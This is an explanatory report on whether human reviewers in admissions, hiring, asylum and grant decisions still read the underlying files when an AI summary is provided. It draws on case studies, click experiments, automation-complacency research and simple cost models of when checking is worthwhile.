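# Do human reviewers still read the file when AI summarises it? Evidence from hiring, admissions, asylum and grant decisions

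## What is an AI summary of an application, and what did reviewers read before there were any?

An AI summary of an application is a short text that a language model writes about a file for the person who has to decide on it. Universities, employers, immigration authorities and research funders receive more material than their staff can comfortably read, and some now place such a summary in front of the file. In this report, "primary materials" means the application, transcript, letters, interview record or case file on which the decision should be based. "Reviewer" means the person who assesses them, whether a recruiter, admissions reader, caseworker, grant reviewer or official.

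Organisations adopt these summaries to save time, but reviewers who have one may stop opening the file and base their decision only on what the summary includes. How serious this risk is depends partly on when in the process reviewers see the summary. It also depends on how much of the file they read before they had summaries, which was often less than applicants imagine.

### One application, from submission to vote

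Harvard's undergraduate admissions are a convenient example because a lawsuit over the use of race put the whole procedure on the record. According to the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019), applicants sent in a form, test scores, a transcript, a personal statement, further essays, and letters from teachers and a school counsellor. Most applicants also had an interview of 45 minutes to an hour with a former student, who wrote a report for the file.

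The file then went to a first reader, the admissions officer responsible for the applicant's high school. First readers generally began with a summary sheet of two to three pages, which already listed the applicant's school, citizenship, test scores, grade average, class rank and race, and had space for ratings and notes. After reviewing the file, the first reader rated the applicant's academic, extracurricular, athletic, personal and overall strength, mostly on a scale from 1 (best) to 4. The first reader also rated the letters of recommendation separately and wrote comments. If the file merited more attention, it went to a second reader, often the chair of the regional group, who also reviewed it and added ratings.

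The regional subcommittee then met, and first readers presented the applicants they saw as real contenders. In some of these meetings, staff projected summary information about the applicant on a screen. Finally, the full committee of forty officers discussed almost everyone the subcommittees had recommended and decided by majority vote. Each officer had electronic access to the complete file. Hiring follows similar steps, with a recruiter as first reader, a shortlist, and an interview panel in place of the committee.

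An AI summary can enter at any of these points. If it comes before the first read, as Harvard's prefilled sheet did, it shapes the first impression of the one person certain to handle the file. Syracuse University has chosen roughly this position, with a short AI-drafted summary attached to each application, according to Higher Ed Dive. Between the first and second readers, a summary replaces a colleague's notes, and in committee it replaces a colleague's spoken presentation. In casework it can condense a long interview, as the UK Home Office's tool does for asylum claims, or supply the factual background of a written decision.

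### A text without a verdict

A summary, in the strict sense, only describes the file and leaves the judgement to the reviewer. Software can also give the reviewer a score, which rates one applicant with a number, a ranking, which places applicants in order, or a recommendation, which proposes an outcome such as "interview" or "reject".

Organisations use this distinction to explain their tools to the public. Norway's Immigration Appeals Board, for instance, is running a pilot in which up to 20 experienced case officers use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for selected preparatory tasks, including writing the background section of draft decisions. According to EUAA's *UNE pilots ‘The AI Lab’ project to explore responsible AI* (2026), a notice from the European Union's asylum agency, the board's privacy policy allows AI to structure and draft a description of a case but not to support the assessment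 itself.

Summarising an application is different from recommending a decision, but a summary can still influence a reviewer's judgement. Suppose a teacher writes of an applicant, "She missed much of the autumn while caring for her father. Since January she has written the best essays I have read in ten years." An AI might summarise this as "teacher praises exceptional essays", "teacher notes long absence, then strong written work" or "performance varied over the year". None of these recommends anything, and each can be defended from the letter. But a reviewer who saw only the third would picture a different student from the one the teacher described, and would have no particular reason to check the letter.

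A background section that gives no verdict can still supply the facts from which the verdict follows, so both its selection of facts and its wording matter. A model that compresses forty pages into one has to leave out nearly everything, and what it keeps reflects some notion of relevance that the reviewer did not choose and usually cannot see. An omission is a fact that matters to the decision and is in the primary materials but not in the summary. In the example, all three versions omit the father's illness. Wording is harder to check, because "varied" and "recovered strongly" can describe the same marks.

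How much of this a reviewer can detect depends on how the summary was made. An extractive summary consists of passages copied from the file, so it cannot invent an award or a conviction. It can still mislead by omitting a neighbouring sentence, for example by quoting "the best essays I have read in ten years" but leaving out the lost autumn. An abstractive summary consists of new text, so it can combine dates from three documents or turn a rambling interview into a chronology. But it can also contain statements that the file does not support, or present an applicant's hesitant claim as a firm one.

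Language models write abstractive summaries unless someone instructs them to quote. Even then, the model generates the quotation, so someone has to compare it with the original to confirm that it is exact. Quotations are easier to check than paraphrases, because a text search can confirm that a copied sentence is in the application. To check a paraphrase, the reviewer has to find the passage, read around it and decide whether the new wording is fair, which is much of the work that the summary was meant to save.

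### Complacency, bias and overreliance

Research on automation has three terms for different human failures, though writers sometimes use them interchangeably.

Automation complacency means checking an automated aid less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The term describes behaviour, so a caseworker who opens no files for a month has been complacent even if every summary that month happened to be sound. Reading less is not complacency in itself, since an accurate summary of a low-stakes matter may warrant very little checking. Calling a reviewer complacent therefore requires some estimate of how often the summaries are wrong.

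Automation bias means giving an automated aid's output more weight than the other evidence justifies. A reviewer who has read the whole file can still do this, for example by noticing that a recommendation letter is more favourable than the summary suggested but going with the summary anyway. Requiring reviewers to read the file would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output when the reviewer could have found the error from the available evidence. If the applicant's school sent the wrong transcript and the model summarised it faithfully, a reviewer who believed the summary did not over-rely on the AI. Experimenters like this measure because they can plant an error and count how many reviewers accept it.

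An omission in a summary is information missing from the text. Automation researchers use the similar term "omission error" for a person's failure to act because an automated aid gave no prompt, as when an operator misses a fault that set off no alarm. An omission in a summary can lead to an omission error, but either can occur without the other.

### Reading times in admissions and hiring

All three terms presuppose some standard of proper reading. Few selection systems before AI met the most obvious one, that a reviewer reads every page of every file. Even the ideal was less settled than the phrase "holistic review" suggests. Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues, in *What are We Talking About When We Talk About Holistic Review?*, studied how 311 admissions officers at selective US colleges used the phrase and found three definitions: whole file, whole person and whole context. Only the "whole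 file" definition centres on reading everything the applicant sent.

Most published reading times come from admissions offices describing their own practice to journalists. Inside Higher Ed reported that the traditional read by a single officer took about 25 to 30 minutes, and Her Campus repeated the figure. At Grinnell College two officers read each application, including the essay, and the decision usually took 15 minutes or less, according to Wake Forest University's *A Rare Behind-the-Scenes Look at the College Admissions Process*. GBH (2016), the Boston public broadcaster, watched a committee at the College of the Holy Cross prepare to spend about two minutes on each of 23 applications, but this is the time for a committee decision and should not be averaged with reading times. The University of Virginia declined to give a number. Its admissions blog said in 2017 that "it depends", because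 some files are quick to read, for example when the reader knows the applicant's high school, and others are slow.

The best-described change in reading practice, at the University of Pennsylvania, did not involve software. Admissions officers there used to read applications alone and then write notes with a recommendation, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2016). Penn replaced this with teams of two who read the same application at the same time in the office, discussed it and agreed on a view. Elite Prep's *What Is Committee-Based Evaluation, and How Will It Affect My College Application?* puts the new time at four to ten minutes per file, down from 25 to 30 minutes plus another five for the written report, and adds that about 85% of files evaluated this way never get another review. These numbers are rough, since Elite Prep is a test-preparation company relaying press reports. A University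 of Pennsylvania blog post on a Wall Street Journal article describes a more drastic version, in which the two readers split the application and each spend about eight minutes on their own part. If that is accurate, neither reads the whole file, and each relies on the other's account of the rest.

Swarthmore College copied the method. Before that, a first reader rated each file and wrote a synopsis to brief a second reader, who then did the same. According to *Admissions office changes method of reviewing applications* (2016) in the student newspaper, The Swarthmore Phoenix, pairing made these synopses obsolete because the two readers could discuss their impressions in person. The dean of admissions also gave some credit to the web-based file system, which reduced the need for "long written summaries" by letting every officer open every file at the same time. The office, under pressure from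 a 41% jump in applications, saved time by abolishing summaries and having two people read each file together. Staff told the paper that the faster method did applicants no harm, and one argued that having to defend a view aloud made hasty reading less likely. However, they had just adopted the system and liked it, and the college had no comparison of outcomes.

Recruiters are commonly said to spend six or seven seconds on each résumé. That figure comes from eye-tracking by Ladders, a careers company, and measures an initial sort, so it is a poor guide to how recruiters treat the candidates they take seriously. There is firmer evidence from hospital residency programmes, which hire newly qualified doctors. *Does the Medical Student Performance Evaluation Change the Decision to Invite Residency Applicants?* examined three US institutions that received 2,905 applications between them. Each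 institution's own screening removed applications before the stage at which the study could look at careful reading, about two thirds of the total, and left 1,001 for review. The researchers had to exclude 103 of those because the programme had already offered an interview before anyone reviewed the medical school's evaluation of the student.

### Panels where three people have read the proposal

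Grant review has a more formal division of labour. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, a panel usually has about 20 members. Three assigned reviewers read each application thoroughly and write critiques before the meeting. *Know Your Audience*, a guide for applicants from NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, says the other members will most likely skim the abstract, the specific aims and the section on significance during a discussion of roughly 15 minutes. Every member then scores the application, including those who have not read it. An older NIAID page, *First-Level Peer Review*, put the number of careful readers at "probably only two". NIH has been open about this, and in an archived list of questions from applicants it answers "No" when asked whether most reviewers read an application before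 the meeting.

The other seventeen largely have a human summary to go on. In the meetings Pier et al. (2016) describe, the chair asks the assigned reviewers to announce their preliminary scores and summarise strengths and weaknesses aloud, the panel discusses the application, the chair sums up, and everyone enters a final score. *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* covered 1,395 applications and found that average scores before and after the meeting were strongly correlated (0.78), though some applications moved a long way, including one that went from 1.70 to 2.90 on a scale where lower is better. The correlation does not distinguish deference to the three readers from ordinary agreement about good proposals, so it is at most suggestive about how far the panel relies on them.

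The number of people who engage with a proposal has recently fallen further. After a lapse in government funding left a backlog, NIH cut the share of applications that panels discuss from about 50% to about 33%. NIH's *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026) explains that applications in the middle third get no discussion and no final score, but programme staff may still recommend them for funding. The panel produces only three written critiques for each of these applications.

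Assigned reviewers may still read carefully. In interviews for *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, external reviewers said they spent from a few hours to several days on one application. One said he spent at most ten hours, and another described reading once for the overall idea and again for the details. These are self-reports, but they suggest that the very few people who read an application read it at length.

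### The Supreme Court's memo pool

The US Supreme Court is probably the longest-running example of people deciding from someone else's summary. Its justices choose cases rather than people, but the task is similar because they select a small number from thousands of petitions for certiorari, which are requests to review a lower court's ruling. Seven of the nine justices, all except Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, take part in the "cert pool", which The Dispatch calls a labour-saving device. One law clerk reads each petition and writes a memo for all seven. The clerk is typically a recent law graduate a few months into the job.

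According to *Seasonal Affective Disorder* (2015), a study of how clerks' inexperience affects petitions, the memo sets out the legal issues, the material facts, the lower court's reasoning and the parties' arguments, then gives the clerk's own analysis and a recommendation to grant or deny. As a partial safeguard, each justice's own clerks can mark up the memo when it arrives. Critics consider this safeguard weak. Erwin Chemerinsky, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that the Court used to have "nine sets of eyes" on each petition and now had one.

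*Seasonal Affective Disorder* reports research by Stras (2006) which found that clerks and justices agree on more than 98% of petitions. This is weak evidence that clerks influence the justices, because the Court grants only around 1% of petitions. A clerk who recommended denial every time would agree with the justices about 99% of the time without influencing anybody.

The timing of petitions gives better evidence. New clerks start in July after a few days of training, and the memos they write over the summer feed a single meeting at the end of September, where the justices dispose of more than 1,800 petitions. The study matched similar petitions from a random sample in Justice Harry Blackmun's papers for the 1987 to 1993 terms, and found that clerks were 36% less likely to recommend a grant in their early memos. Petitions that arrived over the summer were 16% less likely to succeed. Former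 clerks say newcomers are cautious because recommending a grant exposes them to embarrassment, while recommending denial almost never does.

Other scholars blame the number of petitions for tiring the justices, and fatigue may well account for part of the lower grant rate. But it cannot explain why the clerks recommended fewer grants, since they wrote their recommendations before the justices met. The most likely explanation is that a habit of the clerks, unrelated to the merits, influenced the decisions of experienced judges who could have checked the petitions themselves. If this can happen with Supreme Court justices and their carefully chosen clerks, it can presumably happen in a human resources department.

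### Signing without opening

In the most extreme case, the reviewer opened no file at all. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system called PXDX ("procedure-to-diagnosis") at the US health insurer Cigna. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's software checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one the company accepted for that test or procedure, and flagged the mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took about ten seconds.

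Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. Asked whether its doctors could reject claims without examining them, the company said that the description was incorrect and declined to elaborate. The spreadsheet and several former employees contradict Cigna's account. So does Alan Muney, the executive whose team created the list, who told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Members of Cigna's health plans later sued in California, The Hospitalist reported.

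PXDX matched codes against a list and in effect recommended denial. It was not a language model, and its output was not a summary. The doctors were also paid professionals with a monthly scorecard of cases handled, so their work was quite different from an admissions committee's. The case is relevant because the doctors signed denials without reading the patients' files. One patient, himself a physician, kept appealing over a $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor went through his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The evidence had been available throughout to anyone who took the time to read it. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a denial of this kind.

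### What to measure an AI summary against

The grant reviewer had ten hours and the insurance doctor had 1.2 seconds, so there is no single baseline for what reviewers read before AI summaries. The effect of a summary is the difference between what reviewers read when they have one and what the same reviewers, with the same caseload, would read without it. Comparing them with an ideal reader gives a different and usually misleading answer.

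If three members of a twenty-person grant panel read the proposal before AI summaries arrive and three still read it afterwards, the summaries have not reduced careful reading, even though seventeen votes come from people who have not read the text. If one of the three stops, the panel loses a third of its careful reading, but the number of non-readers rises only from seventeen to eighteen. The other seventeen might even benefit from the AI summary, because they would otherwise have skimmed the abstract, which is also a summary and is written by the applicant seeking the grant.

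Researchers have to plan for such a baseline, because few organisations recorded how their staff read applications before the tools arrived. Bastedo et al. (2022) show one way to do this. They recruited admissions staff at eight selective universities and gave them recent applications to their own campuses. Some applications, chosen at random, included a condensed dashboard of data on the applicant's school and neighbourhood. Each application had already been through the college's normal review, so the researchers could compare the new judgements with those the college had made under ordinary pressure.

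A low baseline does not excuse a bad process. The complaint against Cigna's doctors was that they had read almost nothing. AI summaries also differ from most earlier kinds. The clerk's memo, the Swarthmore synopsis and the assigned reviewer's speech each came from someone who had read the papers, and a colleague with a doubt could ask that person a question. When a model writes the summary and everyone downstream relies on it, there may be no such person. Average reading time per reviewer would not necessarily reveal this, so files that nobody has read should be counted separately.

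## Do people read the source less when they have a summary, and why?

Consumers who see an AI summary generally open fewer of the texts behind it. The best measurements come from shopping and search, where websites and browser extensions record what people open. Evidence on professionals is thinner, and none of the click studies involved anyone choosing among applicants. Unlike consumers, reviewers have a duty to read, but they also have other files waiting, and somebody else usually bears the loss when a summary is wrong.

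### Hotel guests and search users

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) tested AI summaries of guest reviews in a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. The summaries raised the purchase rate and shifted users from reading detailed reviews to looking at more hotels, apparently with the time they saved. That may well have been sensible, since reviews of the same hotel often repeat each other. An application has much less repetition. If one teacher's letter is the only document that mentions a father's illness, a reviewer who skips the letter to look at another applicant will not find that fact anywhere else.

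Wang and colleagues also found that summaries and human reviews complemented each other in increasing sales. However, a rise in bookings does not show that guests chose better hotels.

Google now puts an AI-written summary above the results of many searches, with links to some of the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. Users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. The typical summary was 67 words long.

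The comparison is hard to interpret because Google does not add these summaries at random. About 60% of searches that began with a question word produced one, compared with 18% of all searches, and someone who asks a question may only want a short answer. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to find out which produced a summary, so some users in March may have seen a different page.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. The odds of clicking a result were still about half as high when a summary was present, although the gap narrowed for longer queries. They make no causal claim, because the data are observational.

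Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, dealt with this problem by randomising who saw the summaries. They recruited 1,065 US users of the Chrome browser through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The participants installed an extension that logged their searches for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 of them, the extension deleted AI Overviews as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of both groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one. (The rest went to Google's conversational AI Mode, where so many dropped out or installed workarounds that the researchers treat the results as exploratory.)

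When Google had a summary to show, users who saw it clicked an average of 0.38 outside links per search, compared with 0.61 for users who did not see it. Users clicked no outside links in 72% of searches with the summary and 54% without it. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups did not differ significantly, as one would expect if the summary caused the difference. This is the strongest evidence that AI summaries lead people to open sources less often, though it concerns consumers and the paper is a preliminary draft.

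In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%. Users who did click through spent about as long on the page whether or not they had seen a summary, so the summary seems to have had little effect on how people read a source once they opened it. If reviewers behave the same way, an organisation that tracks only the average reading time of opened files could miss a fall in the number of files opened.

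Users without summaries were also just as satisfied with their searches and reported no more difficulty finding information. The summaries changed users' behaviour a good deal but not how they felt about the task, so a staff survey may be a poor way to find out how a summary has affected reading.

Nearly all of the reduction came from pages where the summary appeared above every other result, which happened in more than 80% of cases. On those pages, users clicked 0.32 links per search with the summary and 0.60 without it. When the summary appeared lower down, they clicked 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it. Google chose the positions, so the queries may also have differed between the two groups. But *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) randomised the order of a summary and the product reviews it summarised, and found that whichever text people saw first anchored their judgement.

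Some evidence points the other way. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people who started using chatbots then visited a wider range of websites and increasingly combined the chatbot with ordinary search. The prominence of links may also matter. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) contrasts its findings for Wikipedia with a positive effect other researchers found for Reddit, and suggests that Reddit may benefit because Google's summaries cite and link to it so often.

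Both results are compatible with people reading less of any particular source. The Trip.com users also browsed more widely but read fewer detailed reviews. A reviewer's primary materials are in one fixed file, and browsing the rest of the web is no substitute for opening it.

### Learning from the shorter text

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) report seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. The results support the view that people who learn about a topic from a language model's synthesis risk shallower knowledge than people who use ordinary web search, even when the core facts are the same. Melumad and Yun attribute this to the format, because people who search have to find and combine several sources themselves, whereas a synthesis has already combined them.

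*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that people who received a summary with web links were not motivated to open the sources. This is consistent with the 1% click rate in Pew's data. However, a web link usually opens a whole page, and the reader still has to find the relevant passage. A link to the exact sentence in an application would take much less effort to follow, so we can't tell from low click rates on the web whether reviewers would use one.

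The participants had little reason to make an effort. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and that people who feel responsible for the outcome may behave differently. A reviewer who has to defend an applicant in committee has more reason to know the file.

If the effect does carry over, it is a drawback even when the summary contains no errors. Comparing three reference letters shows a reviewer where they disagree and which writer knew the applicant best. If the reviewer has only read "references are positive", they can repeat the phrase but may be unable to answer a colleague's question about it.

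### Physicians and the patient record

Physicians resemble reviewers more than shoppers do, because they have to reach a professional judgement from a long file. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians each answered 19 questions about the heart failure history of the same eight patients. They had only the electronic record for some patients, but for others they also had an AI summary and could go to the record if the summary seemed incomplete or unreliable.

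The physicians took 9.45 minutes on average with the summary and 10.30 minutes without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). If they had simply copied their answers from the summary, the difference would likely have been larger, so they probably still consulted the record. But there were only eight physicians, and they knew they were in an evaluation. Completion times also don't show which parts of the record they opened.

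*Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* measured reading more directly. It timed 29 physicians on each screen of a chart-review tool while they reviewed three patient cases. Reviews took about 24 minutes on average, ranging from 9 to 57 minutes. Physicians spent 20% of their time on the list of clinical notes and 18% on summaries of the patient's health problems, so they still used the notes when summaries were available. The study did not measure the effect of adding an AI summary, and these shares alone cannot show whether the physicians would have read more notes without the problem summaries.

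*Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, a larger trial registered at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes randomly assigning 284 outpatient physicians to an AI chart summary or usual care for 90 days. According to the trial's title, the aim is to reduce "cognitive task load". A lighter load could mean that physicians find the relevant notes faster or that they have stopped looking for them, and telling which would require access logs.

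### What carries over to a paid reviewer

Reviewers, like consumers, probably read the source less when they have a summary, because it gives them the same opportunity to stop early, but the size of the effect in the consumer results does not carry over. Even without a summary, Pew's users clicked a search result in only 15% of visits, and many of them presumably wanted a phone number or the name of an actor. A reviewer deciding on an asylum claim has a much larger question to answer, and a 67-word summary is unlikely to seem enough.

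Reviewers also have more reason than searchers to read the source. Their job requires it, colleagues may question them, and a rejected applicant may appeal. The file is already on their screen, so they do not have to decide which of ten websites to trust. These differences should make them read more than searchers do.

But a duty to read is not always enough, as the case of Cigna's doctors shows. Another difference is that an admissions reader may get through hundreds of summaries in a month, while a traveller may read a few hotel summaries in a year, so the admissions reader has far more chances to form a habit.

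Consumers also suffer from their own mistakes. A traveller who chooses a hotel because of a misleading summary has to stay there, but a recruiter who rejects someone because of one normally never learns of the mistake, and the applicant may never learn the reason for the rejection.

### The flight simulator experiments

Psychologists studied this kind of behaviour long before language models existed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the classic experiments on automation complacency. Volunteers used a simplified flight simulator to follow a target by hand, manage fuel and monitor a system that was supposed to detect faults automatically. Sometimes the system failed to respond to a fault, and the volunteer had to notice. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied over time for others.

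Volunteers whose automation was consistently reliable were much worse at noticing when it failed than those whose automation varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, volunteers detected failures efficiently under both kinds of automation. So they were able to see the failures, but missed them when the automation was consistently reliable and other work competed for their attention.

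A reviewer with a dependable summary and a long queue is in a similar position, but a simulator fault appears and disappears in real time, while a reviewer can go back to an application. The volunteers also weren't selecting anyone, and they watched gauges rather than read prose. Reading a letter takes more effort than glancing at a gauge, though, so reviewers could be more tempted to skip it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) later reviewed the research on both complacency and automation bias. They concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, and that complacency arises mainly when several tasks compete for attention and persists despite simple practice. Automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions do not reliably prevent it.

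This is bad news for an organisation that plans to rely on experienced staff and a reminder to check the file, though it does not prove that every kind of training fails. In ordinary practice with a good tool, people mostly see it being right, so it is not surprising that they don't become suspicious of it.

### When reading pays the reviewer

Inattention is only part of the explanation. A fully alert reviewer may also decide that reading the file is not worth the effort, and we can use simple algebra to work out when that is the case.

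Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models a reader who can ignore a research paper, trust it, or verify it at a cost. A correct paper is worth V to the reader and an incorrect one does damage D. If the paper is correct with probability ρ, trusting it brings an average payoff of

ρV − (1 − ρ)D.

Suppose that verification costs c and detects an error with probability η. Verifying the paper then brings

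ρV − (1 − ρ)(1 − η)D − c.

The benefit of a correct paper, ρV, is the same under verification and trust, so it cancels out when the two payoffs are compared. Verification has the higher payoff when (1 − ρ)ηD is greater than c.

The same condition applies to a reviewer with an AI summary. Let q be the chance that the summary hides a decisive error, d the chance that reading the file reveals it, L the reviewer's own cost if nobody catches it, and c the reviewer's cost of reading. Reading pays the reviewer when

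q × d × L > c.

In an invented example, d = 0.8, L = 300 and c = 20, with L and c in the same arbitrary unit. If 10% of summaries hide a decisive error, the expected gain from reading a file is 0.10 × 0.8 × 300 = 24. This is more than 20, so the reviewer reads it. If a better model reduces the error rate to 2%, the gain falls to 4.8 and the reviewer stops reading files.

| Summaries with a decisive error | Expected gain from reading a file | Reviewer reads? | Errors in 1,000 files | Errors that slip through |
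|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.0 | Yes | 100 | 20 |
| 9% | 21.6 | Yes | 90 | 18 |
| 8% | 19.2 | No | 80 | 80 |
| 2% | 4.8 | No | 20 | 20 |

The worse model makes 100 errors and the reviewer catches 80 of them, so 20 remain in the decisions. The better model makes only 20 errors, but the reviewer catches none of them, so the decisions contain as many errors as before.

In the middle of the table, lowering the error rate from 9% to 8% raises the number of uncaught errors from 18 to 80, because reading is no longer worthwhile once the error rate drops below about 8.3%, or c / (d × L). Real reviewers would stop reading at different error rates, and many would read only some pages, so the increase would be more gradual. But the model predicts that a fairly good summary can lead to worse decisions than a mediocre one, a possibility that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua has tested with recruiters.

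The employer might still be pleased with the 2% summary. It lets through no more errors than the 10% summary and saves 20,000 units of reading time over 1,000 files, which could be used for more interviews or faster decisions. But the errors may fall on different people. A tired human reader misses things somewhat haphazardly, whereas a language model may repeatedly mishandle the same kind of transcript or the same way of telling a story. Kuhle makes a related point about AI summaries of research, whose errors can be the same for every reader.

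### How reviewers come to trust a summary

The inequality assumes that the reviewer knows q, but reviewers have to estimate it from the files they have read, and a run of correct summaries can easily mislead them.

If 2% of summaries contain a decisive error and reading the file reveals 80% of those errors, about 62% of reviewers who carefully read their first 30 files will find none. If 10% of summaries contain one, about 8% of reviewers will still find none. Those reviewers have good reason, from their own experience, to think the tool is nearly perfect. Once they stop reading the files, they are unlikely to discover the errors.

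Reading also feels pointless when errors are rare. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer has to read about 63 files for every error found. Someone who has found nothing in the last fifty files will probably read the next one less attentively, which lowers d as well. If d dropped from 0.8 to 0.5, reading would no longer be worthwhile even at a 10% error rate, because the expected gain would be only 15.

Adding a second reviewer may not help. At an error rate of 10%, a reviewer who believes that a colleague will read the file and catch 80% of the errors expects a remaining error rate of 2%. The expected gain from also reading it is again 4.8, so the reviewer leaves it to the colleague. If the colleague assumes the same, nobody reads the file and all 100 errors go uncaught.

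### What a longer queue does to reading

Whether a file is worth reading also depends on what else the reviewer could do with the time. Kuhle accounts for this by multiplying the attention a check requires by the value of that attention, which rises as more papers compete for the same readers. A file may take 20 minutes to read in any month, but those minutes are worth more in a busy one. If c in the example rises from 20 to 30, reading is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 12.5%, so the reviewer whose summary has a 10% error rate also stops reading the file.

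When too many files arrive, even a conscientious reviewer can't read them all in full. Someone with 40 hours available who spends 20 minutes on each file can read 120 files. If 1,200 arrive, that is at most one in ten. An AI summary is then a response to the shortage of time as well as a possible cause of less reading, and removing it would not give the reviewer time to read the remaining files.

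The reviewer still has to choose which files to open. In Kuhle's model, readers ignore authors with a low reputation, trust those with a high one and verify only those in between. As attention becomes scarcer, they verify fewer authors, ignoring more at the lower end and trusting more at the upper end. The model is theoretical, but Kuhle cites an experiment on academic referees by Huber and colleagues (2022). In it, referees judged a paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a junior researcher. When only the laureate's name appeared on the paper, 23% recommended rejection. The share rose to 48% among referees who saw no name, and to 65% among those who saw only the junior researcher's. Reputation clearly influenced the referees, but rejection rates do not measure how closely they read.

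Reviewers with AI summaries may similarly decide to open only the borderline files. This is a sensible use of limited time if the summaries are right about which cases are clear. But this method is least likely to uncover the most damaging omissions, because an applicant whose summary omits the one strong point in her favour looks like a clear rejection, and the reviewer has no particular reason to open her file.

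### When the applicant bears the loss

So far L has meant the reviewer's own loss, such as embarrassment, a complaint or extra work after an appeal. The applicant's loss can be much larger. If it is 5,000 in the same invented unit and the error rate is 2%, the expected gain from reading is 0.02 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 80, four times the effort of reading. Over 1,000 files, reading would take 20,000 units of effort, catch 16 errors and spare applicants a total loss of 80,000.

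The reviewer in the example stops reading once the error rate falls below 8.3%. Counting the applicant's loss as well makes reading worthwhile until the rate falls below 0.5%. Between these two rates, the reviewer has reason to skip the file even though the applicant would benefit from someone reading it. A reviewer who skips it may therefore be neither lazy nor confused about how reliable the summary is.

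The right value of L depends on the kind of decision. When a university has a fixed number of places, a wrongly rejected applicant loses a place that somebody else gains, so the net loss may be much smaller than the applicant's own. When an asylum claim is wrongly refused, nobody else gains to offset the loss, and the claimant may be put in danger. An error rate low enough to justify skipping files in admissions could therefore be far too high for asylum decisions.

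An employer can try to close the gap by changing the reviewer's costs. With the 2% summary, reading the file is worthwhile for the reviewer only if the personal cost of a missed error rises from 300 to more than 1,250, or the cost of checking a file falls from 20 to less than 4.8.

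## What do experiments with recruiters and other selectors show?

AI advice changes whom recruiters and other selectors choose, even when they are professionals with all the evidence on the same screen. It is harder to tell whether it also makes them read less. None of the experiments compared reviewers who had a file and an AI summary with reviewers who had only the file. In most of the experiments, the AI gave a recommendation or a score, which, unlike a summary, a reviewer can copy straight into a decision.

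Two of the experiments, one with recruiters and one with people screening health innovations, counted clicks, which give some idea of how much of an application people opened. The others recorded only people's choices. Agreeing with the AI is weak evidence that someone skipped the file, because a person who read all of it may also agree.

### A model in which better AI can lead to worse decisions

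In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI of differing quality to test his model of when people check an AI's work. Like the reading-cost inequality, the model assumes that recruiters check only when the benefit justifies the effort, but it also assumes that they consider the AI's confidence about each candidate.

A candidate is good with probability p. The AI sends a signal s between 0 and 1, and good candidates tend to get higher signals. The probability density of s is a·sᵃ⁻¹ for a good candidate and a·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹ for a bad one, where a stands for the AI's precision. If a = 1, good and bad candidates get the same signals and the AI is useless. As a grows, the signal approaches certainty. After seeing s, the recruiter puts the probability that the candidate is good at

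p·sᵃ⁻¹ / (p·sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − p)·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹).

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one 0. The recruiter can find out the truth first, but this lowers the value of a correct decision to 1 − C, where C is less than 1/2. Finding out is worthwhile only if the probability lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the recruiter follows the AI.

In this model too, a more accurate AI makes fewer errors, but recruiters check it less. Mistakes happen only when the AI is neither useless nor perfect, because recruiters check every candidate if it is useless and have no errors to catch if it is perfect.

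Dell'Acqua proves that a better AI can produce worse decisions, not that it usually does. The outcome depends on the cost of checking. Suppose half the candidates are good, and compare an AI that would be right 75% of the time on its own with one that would be right 85% of the time. The model then gives these results:

| Cost of checking (C) | Candidates not checked, 75% AI | Candidates not checked, 85% AI | Wrong decisions, 75% AI | Wrong decisions, 85% AI |
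|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 51% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 68% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 80% | 9.0% | 7.1% |

Recruiters make more mistakes with the better AI when checking is easy, because they leave half the candidates unchecked, compared with a fifth when they use the worse AI. When checking is hard, they rely heavily on either AI, and the better one gives better results.

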